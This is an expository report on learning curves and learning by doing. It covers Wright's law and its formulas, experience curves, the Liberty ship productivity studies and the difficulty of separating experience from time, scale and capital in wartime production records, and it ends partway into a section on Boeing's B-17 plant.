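# Learning curves, learning by doing and organizational forgetting in production

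## What a learning curve measures

A learning curve relates the labor or cost needed to make one unit of a product to the number of units already made. It usually slopes downward. The hundredth airplane of a model, for example, takes far fewer hours to build than the first. Defense planners use this pattern to budget for aircraft, and energy analysts use it to project the future cost of new technologies. In *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Thompson (2012) ranks the fall in unit cost with cumulative output (all units made since production began) among the best-documented regularities in economics, but finds too little direct evidence for the usual explanation that organizations learn from producing.

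Psychologists drew such curves for individuals before engineers drew them for factories. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) recounts that in 1899 Bryan and Harter measured how telegraph operators mastered their code. According to *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), an article for managers, the commander of an Ohio air base first noticed in 1925 that a whole factory could improve in a similar way.

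### Wright's airplanes

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, began studying in 1922 how the cost of airplanes varies with quantity, and published the results in 1936 as *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* describes his graphs as plotting cost, or one of its components, against the airplane's number in the production sequence. Cost dropped steeply at first and then more gently. On logarithmic scales the curve became a straight line, which means that each doubling of the quantity cut the cost by about the same percentage. This regularity is now called Wright's law. It was based on little data, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other.

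Wright found that material and overhead costs, like labor costs, fell as quantity increased, according to Colasuonno's 1967 thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Wright assumed that the design would change little during the run. His total cost line changed slope at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. The later changes were presumably projections, since the airplane data ended far short of those quantities.

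Wright, whom Mishina quotes, explained that cost fell because workers became more proficient, fewer changes unsettled them, the time for setting up machines and fixtures was spread over more airplanes, and better tooling and standard procedures let the company employ less skilled labor. Mishina points out how closely this follows Adam Smith, who in 1776 explained the output of a pin factory by workers' dexterity, the time they saved by not switching tasks, and machinery. Smith attributed all three to the division of labor, which a large scale of operations makes possible. Scale can also lower cost without any learning, since a plant that spreads one setup over 200 airplanes has lower costs per airplane than one that spreads it over 20. Thompson counts three explanations in Wright's paper, judges that only one is unambiguously learning, and notes that Wright took care not to call the result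 a learning curve, a name others gave it later. Colasuonno preferred "progress curve" because nobody could say how much of the gain came from workers' learning.

### The formula and an 80 percent curve

Wright's law has a short mathematical form:

cost of unit x = a · x^b

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the unit's number in the sequence, and *b* is a negative constant that sets how steeply cost falls. To see what happens at a doubling, put 2x in place of x. The cost becomes a · (2x)^b, which is 2^b times the cost of unit x, whatever x may be. The learning rate is the percentage that disappears at each doubling:

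learning rate = 1 − 2^b

Analysts still use this pair of equations unchanged. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for instance, uses them to project the cost of magnets and lasers.

Aircraft engineers speak of an "80 percent curve" when each doubling of cumulative output reduces cost to 80 percent of its earlier level, a learning rate of 20 percent. The exponent *b* is then log 0.8 divided by log 2, or about −0.322. If the first airplane takes 100,000 hours of labor, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the hundredth about 22,700. Halving the hours takes about 3.1 doublings, because 0.8 to the power 3.1 is roughly a half, and 3.1 doublings mean 8.6 times as many airplanes. The plant therefore needs half as many hours as it did for the first airplane by about the ninth, and half as many as for the hundredth by about the 860th.

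Taken literally, the formula implies that hours would keep falling towards zero. Colasuonno reports that two early investigations, one by P. Guibert and one at Boeing, concluded that real curves flatten after many units. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, found no sign of flattening in the airframe data but could not rule it out for much longer production runs.

A factory with a high learning rate is also not necessarily efficient. The Boeing study pointed out that thorough planning and tooling before production lower the cost of the first unit and leave less to improve, which flattens the curve. A plant that prepared better than the one above might need 50,000 hours for its first airplane and follow a 90 percent curve. Its learning rate would be half as high, but it would build each of its first 59 airplanes in fewer hours than the other plant.

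### Doublings and years

If hours fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, the yearly gain shrinks when annual output is constant. Suppose the plant on the 80 percent curve makes 100 airplanes every year. During the second year its cumulative output doubles, and the hours for the latest airplane fall by 20 percent. The third year adds only half to the total, and hours fall by 12 percent. The eleventh year adds a tenth, and hours fall by 3 percent. In general, one more year after *t* years of constant output raises the total by a fraction 1/*t*, and the yearly gain shrinks to roughly 0.32/*t*. Each doubling still cuts hours by 20 percent, but successive doublings take one year, then two, then four.

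If output instead grows by 40 percent a year, cumulative output soon grows at about the same rate, since recent years make up most of the total. It then doubles about every two years, and hours fall by about 10 percent a year for as long as the growth lasts. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, write the relation in logarithms, where the yearly fall in cost equals the exponent times the yearly growth of cumulative output. In their data on solar panels, the exponent was −0.380 and cumulative output grew by 0.318 a year in logarithmic terms. The product is a fall of 0.121 a year, which matches the fall they measured directly. In ordinary percentages, cumulative output grew by 37 percent a year and the price fell by 11 percent.

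### Different costs and different producers

The formula has two versions. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, guidance from the US Congress's auditing office, associates Wright with the version in which the *average* cost of all units so far falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. J. R. Crawford, working with aircraft data from the Second World War, applied the constant percentage to the cost of the individual unit. The two versions use the same mathematics and differ only in what the variables mean, and US defense analysts more commonly use Crawford's for aircraft (Ahern and Ritschel, 2025).

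The choice of reading matters a good deal in a budget. Suppose the first airplane takes 100,000 hours and the learning curve is 80 percent. On Crawford's reading, the second airplane takes 80,000 hours. On Wright's, the first two average 80,000 hours, so the second takes 60,000. The hundredth airplane takes 22,700 hours on Crawford's reading and about 15,400 on Wright's. All hundred airplanes together take 3.27 million hours on Crawford's reading and 2.27 million on Wright's. Anyone who quotes a learning rate therefore has to say which reading it is based on.

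Labor hours and total cost can also change by very different amounts. Direct labor hours per B-17 bomber airframe delivered by Boeing's main Seattle plant fell 89 percent, from 142,837 in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Over the program, the price the government paid per bomber fell 40 percent, from $242,200 to $144,824. Mishina, who gives both sets of figures, explains that materials dominated the total cost of an airplane. Boeing also improved the bomber in the meantime, so the two prices are for different versions of it.

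In the 1960s, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, extended the idea from labor hours to total cost. Bruce Henderson recalls in *The Experience Curve* that BCG chose the name "experience curve" in 1966 to distinguish this decline in total cost from the familiar decline in labor hours. Its main evidence was a comparison of semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated volume. Some prices fell steadily, by about 25 percent each time volume doubled. Others stayed level for long periods and then dropped steeply. The level periods don't necessarily mean that costs were level, because a price includes the seller's margin, and a firm can hold its price while its costs fall.

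By 1968 BCG was telling clients that costs of every kind, including advertising and research, fell by 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of accumulated output, without limit. The lesson for businesses was to defend market share, since the firm that had produced the most should have the lowest costs. BCG added that the decline was not automatic and depended on competent managers who pushed for it. Henderson later called the effect universal but admitted that nobody had adequately explained its mechanism.

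A learning curve for a whole industry pools the output of rival firms, so it also assumes that every producer gains from every unit that any of them made. This is called complete spillover, where spillover means using experience gained on one product, plant or firm in another. A single plant's curve does not need this assumption. Wright's conjecture, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer restate it, concerned a given model of airplane in a given plant.

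Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, examine that assumption for electrolyzers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Chinese and Western firms both make the two main types, so analysts could draw one shared curve or four separate ones. Suppose all four groups face the same first-unit cost and split output evenly. Each group has then made a quarter of the total, which puts it two doublings behind, and at a learning rate of 20 percent its unit costs are 56 percent higher than a single shared curve would give. Installation work poses a similar problem. Atouife and Jenkins think it plausible that a region learns it mostly from its own projects, because permits and labor markets differ from place to place, whereas improvements in a mass-produced component can reach any region that buys it.

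### How widely learning rates vary

Learning rates vary widely, though the aircraft industry's 20 percent is a common figure. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011) cites a 1984 survey by Dutton and Thomas of more than 100 studies, in which unit cost after a doubling of output ranged from 55 to 108 percent of its earlier level. The learning rates therefore ranged from 45 percent to minus 8 percent, where a negative rate means that costs rose with experience.

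Learning rates vary partly with the kind of work. *Profit from the Learning Curve* links the 80 percent curve to operations that are three-quarters assembly and one-quarter machine work. An even mix gives about 85 percent, and mostly machine-paced work about 90 percent. Werner Hirsch's measurements from 1952, which Colasuonno summarizes, also show faster learning in assembly, where learning rates averaged about 25 percent, than in machining, where they averaged about 13 percent. The usual interpretation was that people can change how they work more readily than a cutting tool can.

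Lafond, Bailey and colleagues compiled a broader set of 51 products and technologies, from chemicals to beer. The table converts some of their estimates into ordinary percentages. The estimates describe experience curves, since they cover whole industries and often use prices where costs are not available.

| Product | Learning rate | Yearly growth of cumulative output | Yearly fall in cost or price |
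|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM memory chips | 38% | 89% | 36% |
| Ethylene | 31% | 12% | 6% |
| Solar panels | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Beer | 15% | 16% | 4% |
| Primary aluminum | 13% | 10% | 2% |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 43% | 4% |

The learning rate for beer was three times as high as for wind turbines, but wind power grew so much faster that both products became cheaper at nearly the same yearly pace.

The highest rates in the compilation deserve little trust. Milk has an exponent of −2.591, which would mean a fall of 83 percent per doubling. But its cumulative output grew by only about 0.7 percent a year, so a doubling would take roughly a century, longer than the 78 years of data. Lafond and colleagues attribute such values to their method of estimating an industry's output before its records begin. When output grows slowly, the method gives a very large starting total, which makes later growth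 proportionally small and the exponent larger in magnitude. The sample is also biased towards successful technologies, because it draws on already published experience curves and on technologies that had improved significantly.

Even a well-studied product has no single agreed learning rate. Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run statistics, gives 20 percent for solar panels, a little below the 23 percent in the table. Atouife and Jenkins note that the cost of nuclear reactors has at times risen with experience worldwide, while evidence from South Korea suggests that one country can still learn to build them more cheaply. For electrolyzers, Atouife and Jenkins assume a rate of 20 percent and also test 15 and 25 percent. To halve the cost, cumulative output must grow about fivefold at 25 percent but about nineteenfold at 15 percent.

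A curve that fits past data closely can still forecast poorly. According to Colasuonno's summary, Alchian found that an industry-wide average curve mispredicted the labor for the first 1,000 aircraft of a model by 25 percent on average. Curves he fitted to the particular manufacturer's own record were off by 22 percent.

### The curve and the causal claim

This report has so far used "learning" as a label for a pattern, and some analysts mean nothing more by it. CNA, a US defense research organization, applies the word to any fall in unit cost as production proceeds, even when the saving comes from cheaper suppliers or quantity discounts. Learning by doing is the stronger claim that producing itself makes a producer more efficient. Its classic statement in economics is Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper, *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, which treated experience as a source of productivity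 growth. On this view, cumulative output is a proxy for something harder to observe. Mishina describes two candidates: the practice workers get on the job, and the feedback engineers receive from the shop floor about what is hard to make.

The shape of the curve is not enough to establish whether the claim is true. Novikov offers a simple model in which a learner masters each situation on first meeting it. The level of learning is the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered. If all situations are equally common, the remaining errors decline exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, the learner masters the common ones quickly but meets new rare ones less and less often, and the result can be a power law like Wright's. A factory where frequent problems appear in the first weeks and unusual ones appear years later would fit that description. But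 Novikov identifies other mechanisms that produce curves of the same shape, and concludes that the curve alone does not show what is happening inside the learner. Time, scale and research could also lower costs while output accumulates, and a firm may lose experience as well as gain it.

The difference between the pattern and the causal claim matters for predictions about artificial intelligence. Some people expect an industrial explosion, in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating pace. If know-how, the practical and often unwritten knowledge of how to make something, comes only from producing, then even a very capable AI would have to build many slow, expensive units before it could build cheap ones. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), a study of robotics and similar fields, models learning this way, with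 early capacity adding to both production and later learning. Lapré disputes the plain curve's assumption that a firm can learn faster from its own experience only by producing more, and cites factories where deliberate engineering work and quality projects also brought improvement, though not reliably. How much faster an AI-run industry could learn depends on how much of the fall in cost came from producing, and some of the best records for finding out come from the shipyards and aircraft plants of the Second World War.

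## Liberty ships and the case for learning by doing

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. The US Maritime Commission, which ran the country's merchant shipbuilding, launched the program in 1941, and over four years 16 yards delivered 2,580 ships of the standard type. According to Thompson's archival study *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), this was by far the largest run of a single ship design ever.

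Shipbuilders normally did most of their work on the ways, the berths where they lay a keel and later launch the hull, but the Liberty yards built sections of each ship elsewhere. Steel plates entered the yard on the inland side and passed through a large prefabrication area, where workers welded them into sections. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the hull. After the launch, workers finished the painting, joinery and electrical work at a nearby dock, and another keel usually lay on the empty way within a day. Each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welders made up about a third of the direct labor. Prefabrication freed the ways sooner. It also saved labor, because welders could hold the plates in positions that suited automatic machines.

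### Searle, Rapping and a clean experiment

Between December 1941 and December 1944, the hours needed to build a Liberty ship fell by 55 percent. Output per hour in the yards therefore rose by 122 percent, or about 30 percent a year compounded. Rapping, an economist who studied the program in 1965, compared this with the American economy as a whole, where output per hour rose by 2.4 percent a year between 1909 and 1961.

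The industry average understates how much individual yards improved, because new yards kept joining the program and each needed the most hours per ship when it started. Searle (1945), in *Productivity changes in selected wartime shipbuilding programs*, a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, therefore looked at yards one at a time. Hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent with each doubling of a yard's cumulative output.

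Rapping wanted to know whether experience still mattered after allowing for labor, equipment and the passage of time. He pooled monthly data from 15 yards and fitted a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs used:

y = A · e^(λt) · W^α · L^β · Y^γ

Here *y* is the tonnage a yard delivers in a month, *W* is the number of ways in operation, *L* is hours of labor and *Y* is the yard's cumulative output. *A* is a constant, and the term with *t* allows for technical progress at a steady rate. The exponent γ, which measures learning, averaged 0.23 over six versions of the regression. At that value, when cumulative output doubled, the same ways and hours of labor produced 17 percent more tonnage. That is about 15 percent fewer hours per ton, which is within Searle's range. Calendar time had no significant effect once Rapping included cumulative output. The main findings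 held when Argote, Beckman and Epple added labor turnover to the analysis in 1990.

The Liberty ships looked like the test of learning by doing that economists needed. *Learning and Liberty Ships, P. Thompson* (afinetheorem, 2015), a post on an economics blog, lists the requirements for such a test: different groups repeatedly make an easily measured product with the same capital and technology, and somebody records everything. *Making a Miracle* (Lucas, 1993), a lecture on how some economies grow very fast, put most weight on what people learn on the job and used the Liberty ships as the best evidence for it. Lucas was impressed by "the cleanness of the experiment". If neither the ship nor the equipment changed, little except experience was left to explain the fall in hours.

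Rapping was more careful than many who cited him, and urged "extreme caution" in reading the regressions. In explaining why wartime shipbuilding was a good place to look for learning, he cited inexperienced workers and managers new to shipbuilding, but also the introduction of mass production techniques. A change of technique can save labor even if no one learned it by building ships.

### What the Calship records contained

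Thompson went to the US National Archives for the records Rapping had lacked. The most detailed records came from the California Shipbuilding Corporation, or Calship, in Los Angeles, which built 336 Liberty ships, 30 of them tankers. Government auditors at the yard had checked its spending ship by ship, so Thompson could track the hours spent on each ship. He also collected summary figures for the other large yards.

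| Yard | Hours, first ship | Hours, record ship | Hours, last ship | Days, first ship | Days, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735,000 | 406,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 302,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 | 412,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 294,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 |

Calship's hours per ship fell by 73 percent from the first Liberty to the last, and the cost of a ship fell by 29 percent, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million. The record ship, the *Finley Peter Dunne*, took the fewest hours and left the yard in June 1943, almost a year before the last one. The last ship took more hours than the record ship in all four yards, and 80 percent more in Oregon. A learning curve that depends only on cumulative output can't turn upward, so something else was also affecting hours, at least late in the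 program.

The measure of capital was the weakest part of the earlier work. Rapping had used the number of ways as a proxy for all of a yard's equipment, but that number hardly changed after a yard opened, while the equipment around the ways changed a great deal. At Calship, the first two grants, in January and April 1941, paid for the ways and their supporting facilities and made up only a third of what the Maritime Commission eventually authorized. In January 1942, after workers had laid 19 keels, the Commission approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication buildings and automatic welding. In June, after 50 keels, it approved another $1.9 million for more welding equipment and for bigger cranes, which let the yard assemble larger sections before lifting them.

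Equipment also differed between yards. In four yards with above-average productivity, cranes could lift an average of 41 tons per way, compared with 27 tons in three yards with below-average productivity. But Bethlehem-Fairfield, one of the less productive three, had the most machinery per way of all seven, measured in dollars.

Calship received new equipment while it was turning out ships, so its cumulative output and cumulative capital authorizations rose together. The correlation between their logarithms was 0.91, compared with 0.72 for capital and calendar time. Rapping's result survived when he allowed for time because cumulative output tracked the missing capital more closely than the calendar did. Thompson ran Rapping's equation on the Calship data and got an exponent of 0.30 for cumulative output. When he replaced cumulative output with capital authorizations, he got 0.34, so either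 variable could stand in for the other. For the same reason, a correlation of 0.91 can't establish that capital was the real cause and experience only a proxy for it.

### Building ships in an unfinished yard

Calship laid its first keel in May 1941, four months after construction of the yard began. The yard did not yet have all its cranes and prefabrication buildings, so workers had to assemble the early ships largely on the ways, which took more labor. Admiral Howard Vickery, vice-chairman of the Maritime Commission, told Congress that a yard needed about a year before it was really producing. Records from a yard in South Portland, Maine, show that more than three months after it laid its first keel, three of its seven planned cranes were working, and workers were welding two of the four ships under construction mostly by hand.

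No record gives the date when the Calship yard was completed, so Thompson inferred it from production figures for its ships. Hours per ship fluctuated until the 21st keel, in late January 1942, and then fell fairly steadily. The 20th ship took 157 days from keel to delivery, while the 21st, begun two weeks later, took 119. Learning is unlikely to explain that much improvement in two weeks, but a newly available crane or workshop easily could. Thompson concluded that the first 20 ships were built by a different method and excluded them from the rest of the analysis.

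### Ships that broke

In January 1943 the one-day-old tanker *Schenectady* split in two in calm water at its dock in Oregon, with a noise audible a mile away. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered fractures serious enough to sink or endanger them, and another 291 had lesser fractures that could have become dangerous. Calship built 306 standard Liberties, of which 63 eventually fractured, 19 seriously.

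Bad welding was one cause. Some yards paid bonuses for speed, and a few welders saved time by filling joints with loose metal and covering it with a thin weld, which left the joints weak. At Calship, some poorly skilled welders passed off other people's test plates as their own. The American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, also pushed for speed. Early in 1942 it told yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than making them fully durable.

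Thompson estimated how the probability of a fracture varied with the hours of direct labor used to build a ship, controlling for its years of service, its date and the design changes that the Commission ordered in the spring of 1943. Before those changes, the estimated probability rose from about zero for a ship that took 1.25 million hours to almost a third for one that took 350,000. With the changes, the probability for a 350,000-hour ship was about a tenth. Ships built with fewer hours were still more likely to fracture after Thompson controlled for their place in the production order.

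Haste may not be the only reason. In late 1942, yards expanded automatic welding, which saved labor but, as they first used it, weakened some critical joints. Low labor hours may therefore partly reflect the use of automatic welding. Under either explanation, a ship built in 1943 was a slightly different product from one built in 1941, and later repairs offset part of the apparent saving in labor.

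### The 1997 breakdown

Thompson then tried to divide Calship's whole gain among its causes. He attributed the improvement over the first 20 ships, a 45 percent fall in hours, entirely to the completion of the yard. For the remaining ships he estimated this equation:

ln q = β₀ + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln L + u

Here *q* is the hours a ship took, with an allowance for expected losses from fractures. *k* is the capital in use when workers laid the keel, *L* is the yard's total employment that month in hours, and *u* is what the equation leaves unexplained. The archives did not hold all the data, and Thompson describes some figures as creative guesswork. He assumed, for example, that new equipment came into use at a rate of $1 million a month, starting ten days after the Commission approved the money, and that a serious fracture took 150,000 hours to repair and kept the ship out of service for two months.

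In the preferred estimate, 1 percent more capital reduced hours per ship by 1.6 percent, and 1 percent more employment increased them by 0.6 percent. By the end of the program, new capital had cut hours by 70 percent and workforce growth had raised them by 30 percent. Fractures hardly affected this calculation, since their expected cost never exceeded 3 percent of the initial labor. About 5 percent of the fall in hours remained unexplained on average, and 10 percent at most. Thompson concluded that this left nothing for learning by doing to explain.

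The method does not support so strong a conclusion. Because the dates at which equipment came into use were guesses, an ordinary regression could misjudge the effect of capital. Thompson therefore used two instruments, the date of the keel and cumulative output. An instrument must be related to capital but have no effect of its own on hours per ship. Cumulative output meets that condition only if building ships reduced hours solely through capital, which rules out learning by doing from the start. Thompson in effect credited capital with whatever experience had contributed, so the remaining 5 percent is not an estimate of learning.

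The size of the capital effect is a reason to suspect that this happened. The estimates imply that doubling Calship's equipment, with the same workforce, would have tripled the number of ships it built, and that doubling both would have quadrupled it. It is hard to believe that cranes and welding machines alone were so productive, although prefabrication may have brought real economies of scale, and Rapping had also found large ones. An effect this large is what one would expect if the estimate for capital also included the effect of experience. An ordinary regression that used no instruments and also left out experience still implied that doubling equipment would multiply output by about 2.4, so the instruments are not the only source of the problem.

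The treatment of the first 20 ships has a similar weakness. Going from the first ship to the 21st takes 4.4 doublings, more than half of the 8.4 in Calship's Liberty run. Even at 12 percent per doubling, the bottom of Searle's range, hours would have fallen by 43 percent over those ships, almost exactly the fall that Thompson assigned to the unfinished yard. The unfinished yard certainly added to the labor needed, but workers who had never built a ship were also building their first ones in those months, and the records are not enough to determine how much each factor mattered.

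Leaving out the early ships doesn't remove the learning curve either. Hours fell 45 percent from 1.735 million to about 950,000 for the 21st ship, and the last ship, number 336, took half of that. Cumulative output doubled four times between those two ships, so the implied learning rate is 16 percent per doubling. That figure combines the effects of practice and new equipment, but it shows that the pattern Searle found was not just a result of starting production too early.

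### Did experience decide what the yards bought?

A defender of learning by doing can accept that capital mattered but argue that experience guided the investment. Managers who have built 50 ships know which crane is holding up the line. If they buy a bigger one, the saving counts as an effect of capital, even though they learned from experience what to buy. Vickery's testimony gives this some support. He said that requests for more equipment often came from people thinking of something new they wanted, "like the youngster with candy who wants more". He also went from yard to yard, telling each one what the others were doing better.

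Thompson replied that the timing of the large investments at Calship followed the course of the war. On January 16, 1942, just after the United States entered the war, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships and the Commission approved the new prefabrication plant. On June 16, after unexpectedly heavy losses to submarines in the Atlantic, Calship received both a contract for 60 ships and the money for larger cranes. Officials justified both investments by the need to deliver more ships faster.

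This is good evidence about when the money came, and it rules out the idea that Calship's capital grew only as managers gradually discovered bottlenecks. It is weaker evidence about how the yard used the money. A yard starting from nothing in June 1942 might not have known that heavier cranes were worth more than additional ways. The contracts also depended on experience. Thompson notes that the Commission favored West Coast yards for expansion because of their outstanding record. Productive yards thus received more orders and equipment, so cumulative output and capital were partly results of high productivity as well as possible causes of it.

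If most of the gain came from cranes and finished workshops, a producer who knew in advance what to install could have achieved it from the first ship. If it came from learning on the job what to install, at least one yard had to build its early ships slowly, but not necessarily every yard.

### What survives

Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, is more cautious than the 1997 paper, which had found nothing for learning to explain. It offers new estimates of how much learning contributed and reports that the estimated rate is sensitive to whether the analysis includes the capital data. It also concludes that the yards achieved part of their measured gain at the expense of quality. These findings count against the older estimates, which left capital out, but do not require learning to have been zero.

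In *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, Thornton and Thompson (2001) used new data on wartime shipbuilding to examine learning spillovers between yards. They found that spillovers were a significant source of productivity growth and may have contributed more than each yard's own experience, even though a yard gained only a little from any one ship built elsewhere. These small gains added up because the other yards built so many ships. For example, if 16 yards each build the same number of ships, a yard that learns a fifteenth as much from another yard's ship as from its own will learn as much from the other 15 yards combined as from its own production.

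The Liberty program is therefore still good evidence that hours per ship fall steeply as output accumulates, and reasonable evidence that shipbuilders learned, partly from one another. It is poor evidence for how much they learned, because Searle's 12 to 24 percent fall in hours per doubling of output includes the effects of new cranes, finished workshops and weaker welds, and any estimate that excludes these effects depends largely on the assumptions used to remove them. Researchers have also used the same yards to study organizational forgetting, and Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, again found much smaller effects than earlier studies had. To measure the contribution of experience more reliably, researchers need products for which output, equipment and time did not all increase together as they did at Calship.

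## Experience compared with time, scale and research as causes of falling cost

If two factories each build a thousand identical machines, one in a year and the other in ten, they end with the same cumulative output but differ in almost everything else that could lower the cost of a machine. Competing explanations of the learning curve therefore predict different results for the two factories.

One factory might build a thousand machines in a year and another take a decade. If only experience matters, the thousandth machine costs the same in both, about 11 percent as much as the first on an 80 percent curve. If only calendar time matters, costs fall through progress that would have come whatever the factory did, such as better machine tools or cheaper materials. At 10 percent a year, the slow factory's costs fall by 65 percent over the decade and the fast factory's by 10 percent in its one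 year.

The current rate of production could also affect costs. A factory that makes a thousand machines a year can divide the work more finely than one that makes a hundred, and it can keep specialized equipment busy. Its costs would be lower from the start, but it would lose the advantage as soon as it slowed down. If capital is the cause, costs fall when a new crane or press starts work, regardless of how many machines the factory has already made. This may have happened at Calship. The value of deliberate research depends on expected sales. If each factory expects to make a thousand machines in total, a process change that saves $100 per machine is worth up to $100,000 to either one, but the slower factory has more time to find it before most of its machines are built.

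Fixing the number of machines in advance also rules out reverse causation. In an ordinary market, a firm whose costs fall for reasons unrelated to experience can lower its price and sell more. Its records will then show low costs alongside high cumulative output, even though the low costs came first.

### Why ordinary records cannot separate the causes

In most industries output grows by a roughly constant percentage a year, and experience and time then become almost impossible to tell apart. If output grows at a rate *g*, cumulative output soon grows at *g* as well, so its logarithm is a straight line in time. Suppose that cost really depends on both:

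log cost = constant − a · t − b · log(cumulative output)

Here *a* is the yearly fall in cost that comes with time, and *b* measures the effect of experience. Since the last logarithm grows by *g* a year, cost falls by a + b·g a year, and the records show only this sum. For example, if output grows by 20 percent a year and cost falls by 6 percent, both in logarithmic terms, experience may account for all of the fall (b = 0.3, a = 0), none of it (b = 0, a = 0.06) or half of it (b = 0.15, a = 0.03). All three versions fit the past perfectly, but if output began to grow twice as fast, cost would fall by 12 percent a year in the first case, 6 percent in the second and 9 percent in the third.

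Fluctuations in output should help separate the effect of experience from that of time, but cumulative output smooths most of them away. In procurement by the US Army Air Forces from 1942 to early 1944, the monthly growth rate of output typically differed from its average by 4.7 percentage points, while that of cumulative output differed by only 0.6.

Economists call the difficulty of separating experience from time, scale and research an identification problem, because several causal explanations fit the same data. One contributor to *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), a National Academies workshop summary, warned that this problem generally makes estimates of learning too high. A model used to find the cheapest energy policy will then favor technologies whose learning rates are high only because of statistical error.

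Researchers can try to separate the effects of experience and time by adding a time trend to the regression, but the two variables move together so closely that small changes in the data or method alter how much of the fall in cost is attributed to each. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives examples. Adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience in a 2006 study of renewable energy by Papineau, and it changed some estimates by more than a factor of ten in a 2014 paper by William Nordhaus.

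Reverse causation can produce a convincing learning curve without any learning. Suppose costs and prices fall by 3 percent a year for reasons unrelated to production, and buyers purchase 3 percent more for each 1 percent cut in price. Output then grows by 9 percent a year, and cumulative output soon grows at the same rate. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output gets an exponent of −3/9, or −0.33, which is a learning rate of 21 percent. This is almost the same as the aircraft industry's usual rate, but here it reflects only how sensitive buyers are to price.

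Lafond and colleagues report that Thompson tested the point by simulation in 2012. In the simulated industry, buyers responded to price, and cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next. Experience therefore had no effect on cost, but the usual regressions still showed one. When cost fell by chance, sales rose and added to cumulative output, and because the disturbances persisted, cost was still low in the periods that followed.

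### War orders as a natural experiment

Production during the Second World War makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from other causes of falling cost than peacetime production does. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which coordinated American war industry, put speed of delivery first among its criteria for placing contracts and did not include price. Orders also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative output did not grow at a steady rate over time.

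Production of Ford's M-20 armored car began in May 1943, reached 400 cars a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring. Hours per car fell more or less continuously throughout. Economies of scale can't explain why hours kept falling as output dropped, though experience and time both could.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of records. The first contains 152 monthly series of labor hours per unit, mostly for aircraft plants, with some for ships and for vehicles from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated how much cost fell with experience and how much it fell at a steady rate over time, regardless of experience.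 The table gives their exponents as learning rates.

| Records | Monthly fall in hours, cost or price | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Their conclusion is that experience and time contributed about equally. The current rate of production added almost nothing once they had allowed for both.

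These averages combine very different results for different products. Adding a time trend hardly changed the estimated effect of experience for several branches of the War Department, including the one that bought weapons and ammunition, but it reversed the estimate's sign for medical and chemical supplies. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The effect on labor hours remained when they applied the same test.

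Another uncertainty is how much experience producers had before the war. For aircraft, Lafond and colleagues assumed prior experience equal to a fifth of wartime output, since manufacturers had built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it. Changing such assumptions often increased the share of the fall in cost attributed to time, but no plausible change raised that share above about 70 percent.

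The time trend in the records of labor hours is 2.2 percent a month, or about 23 percent a year. That is roughly ten times the long-run growth of output per hour in the American economy, too fast to come from general technical progress alone. The trend probably includes other wartime changes, such as new equipment, methods copied from the car industry and know-how that passed between plants. Bahk and Gort (1993), an earlier study of plant records cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that the effect of calendar time vanished or reversed after allowing for the age of a plant's equipment. When Lafond and colleagues analyzed the level of hours instead of its monthly changes, the trend shrank to between 5 and 7 percent a year and was hard to distinguish from zero, which would mean that experience explains nearly all of the fall in hours.

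"Experience" has a broad meaning in these estimates as well. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product, and they note that cumulative output can stand in for anything that grows with it, including research. Their result is good evidence that large orders make a product cheaper sooner than waiting would, but weaker evidence that workers and managers learned by producing.

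### The bomber plant that slowed down

Boeing built nearly all of its B-17 bombers at Plant No. 2 in Seattle, and the plant's records are detailed enough to compare the possible causes of falling cost. Mishina found that capital explains little of the 89 percent fall in labor hours per airframe. Of the $17.4 million Boeing invested in the plant for the war, 69 percent was in place by the end of 1941 and 96 percent by the end of 1942, but hours kept falling until August 1944.

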